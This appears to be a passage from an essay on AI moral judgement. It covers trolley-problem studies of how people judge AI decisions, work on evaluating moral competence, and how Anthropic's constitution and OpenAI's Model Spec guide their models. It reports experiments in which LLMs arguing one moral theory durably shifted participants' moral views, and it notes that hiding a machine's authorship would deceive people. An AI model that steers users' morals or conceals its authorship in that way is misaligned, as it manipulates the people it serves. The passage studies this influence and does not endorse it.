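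Later results have been inconsistent. Takanori Komatsu and colleagues found in 2021 that people's judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on whether it acted. Zhang and colleagues then ran three experiments in which university students read about either a railway worker or an AI program and rated its conduct on 100-point scales.

In the first experiment, 195 students judged the switch case. Whatever the program did, they rated its behaviour as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and blamed it more (44 against 32), but they did not rate its behaviour as significantly less permissible or more wrong. In the second experiment, 194 students judged the footbridge case. They judged a push much more harshly than doing nothing, but it made no difference who did the pushing.

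Zhang and colleagues suggest that the horror of the push focuses people on the act, whereas the calmer switch case leaves them free to consider whether a machine should be deciding at all. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and their third experiment gives it only modest support. When 236 students judged both cases, the difference in blame in the switch case shrank to about four points. The students rated the program's behaviour in that case as less permissible than the worker's (50 against 59), but there was only weak evidence that this difference was larger than in the footbridge case.

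In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions about life and death. Giving a machine human intuitions will not satisfy people who object to it making the decision at all. The argument from acceptance therefore supports asking people what they want from machines, including which decisions machines should make. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment at least judged what a self-driving car should do, while Delphi learned mostly from judgements of everyday human conduct.

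### Machines that change the judgements they copy

People's opinion of a moral answer also depends on where they think it came from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning as better than people's on almost every measure. Yet in the moral Turing test described earlier, people agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written. A developer could win more agreement by hiding that an answer came from a machine, but this would deceive people.

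The judgements themselves may also shift. In the first experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they judged each one again after discussing it with the study's deontological or utilitarian model. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas alone again. The two groups had started out alike. The table shows the differences between them in standard deviations.

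| | Just after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger deontological inclination in the group with the deontological model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Stronger utilitarian inclination in the group with the utilitarian model | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The effects were large and lasting. The researchers take this as a sign that participants had internalised the principles. But participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have just remembered the model's response to a particular dilemma.

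The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model. The researchers also asked all participants about 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not covered. Participants who had talked to the deontological model had stronger deontological inclinations, which were associated with less support for new policies as varied as abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination and compulsory military service. The researchers suggest that deontological thinking makes people reluctant to endorse any change that might violate a moral value. They found no comparable effect of the utilitarian model. The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas because the researchers did not randomly assign participants' inclinations and could only estimate statistically how the change in them affected policy views.

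The models in these experiments consistently argued for one theory, which ordinary chatbots do not do. But a model that always gives the majority's answer could have a similar influence. Suppose 55% of people hold the view that the model gives. If each round of conversations persuades a tenth of those who still disagree, 73% will hold it after five rounds. The model's measured agreement with people will have risen by the same amount, even though the model has not changed. Researchers need a record of what people thought before they used the model, or a comparison group that never used it, to tell whether it learned people's views or changed them.

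### Testing competence instead of answers

Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities propose a different goal in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., 2026), published in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that developers should test for competence, partly because it helps predict how a model will behave in new situations.

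*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Haas and colleagues begin from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Mikhail also uses. But in Mikhail's sense, a person's moral competence may consist of good or bad rules. Haas and colleagues count a model as competent only if it responds to what actually matters, so their definition already includes a moral standard.

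A model may repeat a good answer from its training text without working it out, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication that interviewed their co-author Joshua May, they want tests to use cases the models have not seen, such as one about artificial insemination with very complicated family relationships. They would also ask each question in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

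The tests would then change details of each case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should depend on the party but not on the day.

This test works well when everyone agrees about which details matter. But suppose a model forbids pushing the man off the footbridge with a pole and allows dropping him through a trapdoor. Someone who wants machines to match people might be pleased, since people also object less to the trapdoor. Greene would say that the model had responded to an irrelevant detail. Evaluators cannot mark the answer until somebody decides whether muscular force matters. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral standards vary between cultures and suggest a global effort to develop tests for different ones. That would make the tests less tied to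 one culture, but developers would still not know what to do when a culture's standards are in dispute.

Other researchers have tried to evaluate models without needing an agreed answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), recommend assessing the quality of a model's reasoning and how well users can steer it, rather than the accuracy of its verdicts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model identifies the same moral features in a case after changes that should make no moral difference. It compares the two answers directly, so it does not rely on another language model whose own moral sensitivity is unproven. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with people. Stability and coherence are worth having, but a model could be stable while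 consistently failing to notice whether anyone had consented.

Kilov and colleagues tested how well AI models notice the morally important features of a situation. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. In new cases, where the important features were mixed in with irrelevant detail, several models did significantly worse than people. Trolley problems are poor preparation for such cases because they leave out almost everything except the moral choice.

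The bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026) argues in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* that ethics needs emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as logic, and that a machine with much better logic might still fail to recognise an ethical problem. The results fit his view, but they do not show that emotion is what the models lack. More varied training cases might also help.

### What laboratories tell their models

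Companies that build language models have to give them some guidance before these disputes are settled. In its published constitution for the model Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when people are uncertain or disagree about morality. An essay in Lawfare describes the document as a form of Aristotle's virtue ethics, because Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating good judgement to laying down rules.

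The constitution also encourages Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to reflective equilibrium. But it asks for a strong default towards conventional behaviour, whatever Claude concludes through argument. Anthropic has in effect adopted the correcting approach for moral thinking and something closer to matching for conduct. This combination makes sense if a model's reasoning may have faults that neither the model nor its developers can detect.

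OpenAI said in March 2026 that the aims of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, are to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm and maintain the company's licence to operate. These are aims for a product, not a theory of what makes acts right. The last gives OpenAI a reason to care what the public will accept, whether or not the public is right. An earlier revision also committed OpenAI to "intellectual freedom", meaning that its models should help people explore and debate controversial subjects. A model that sets out several positions may push its users towards one moral theory less than the models in the persuasion experiments did, though its choice of positions could still influence them.

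*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a critique of Anthropic's approach, argues that a blend of everyone's intuitions is better than most alternatives but will not be good enough. It says that professional ethicists and ordinary people both badly misjudge questions that involve large numbers, economics or long-term strategy. Greene would agree that intuitions are unreliable on unfamiliar problems like these. But a model's own calculations are also hardest to check on such problems, so a developer who lets the model override common intuitions needs good evidence that its reasoning is better.
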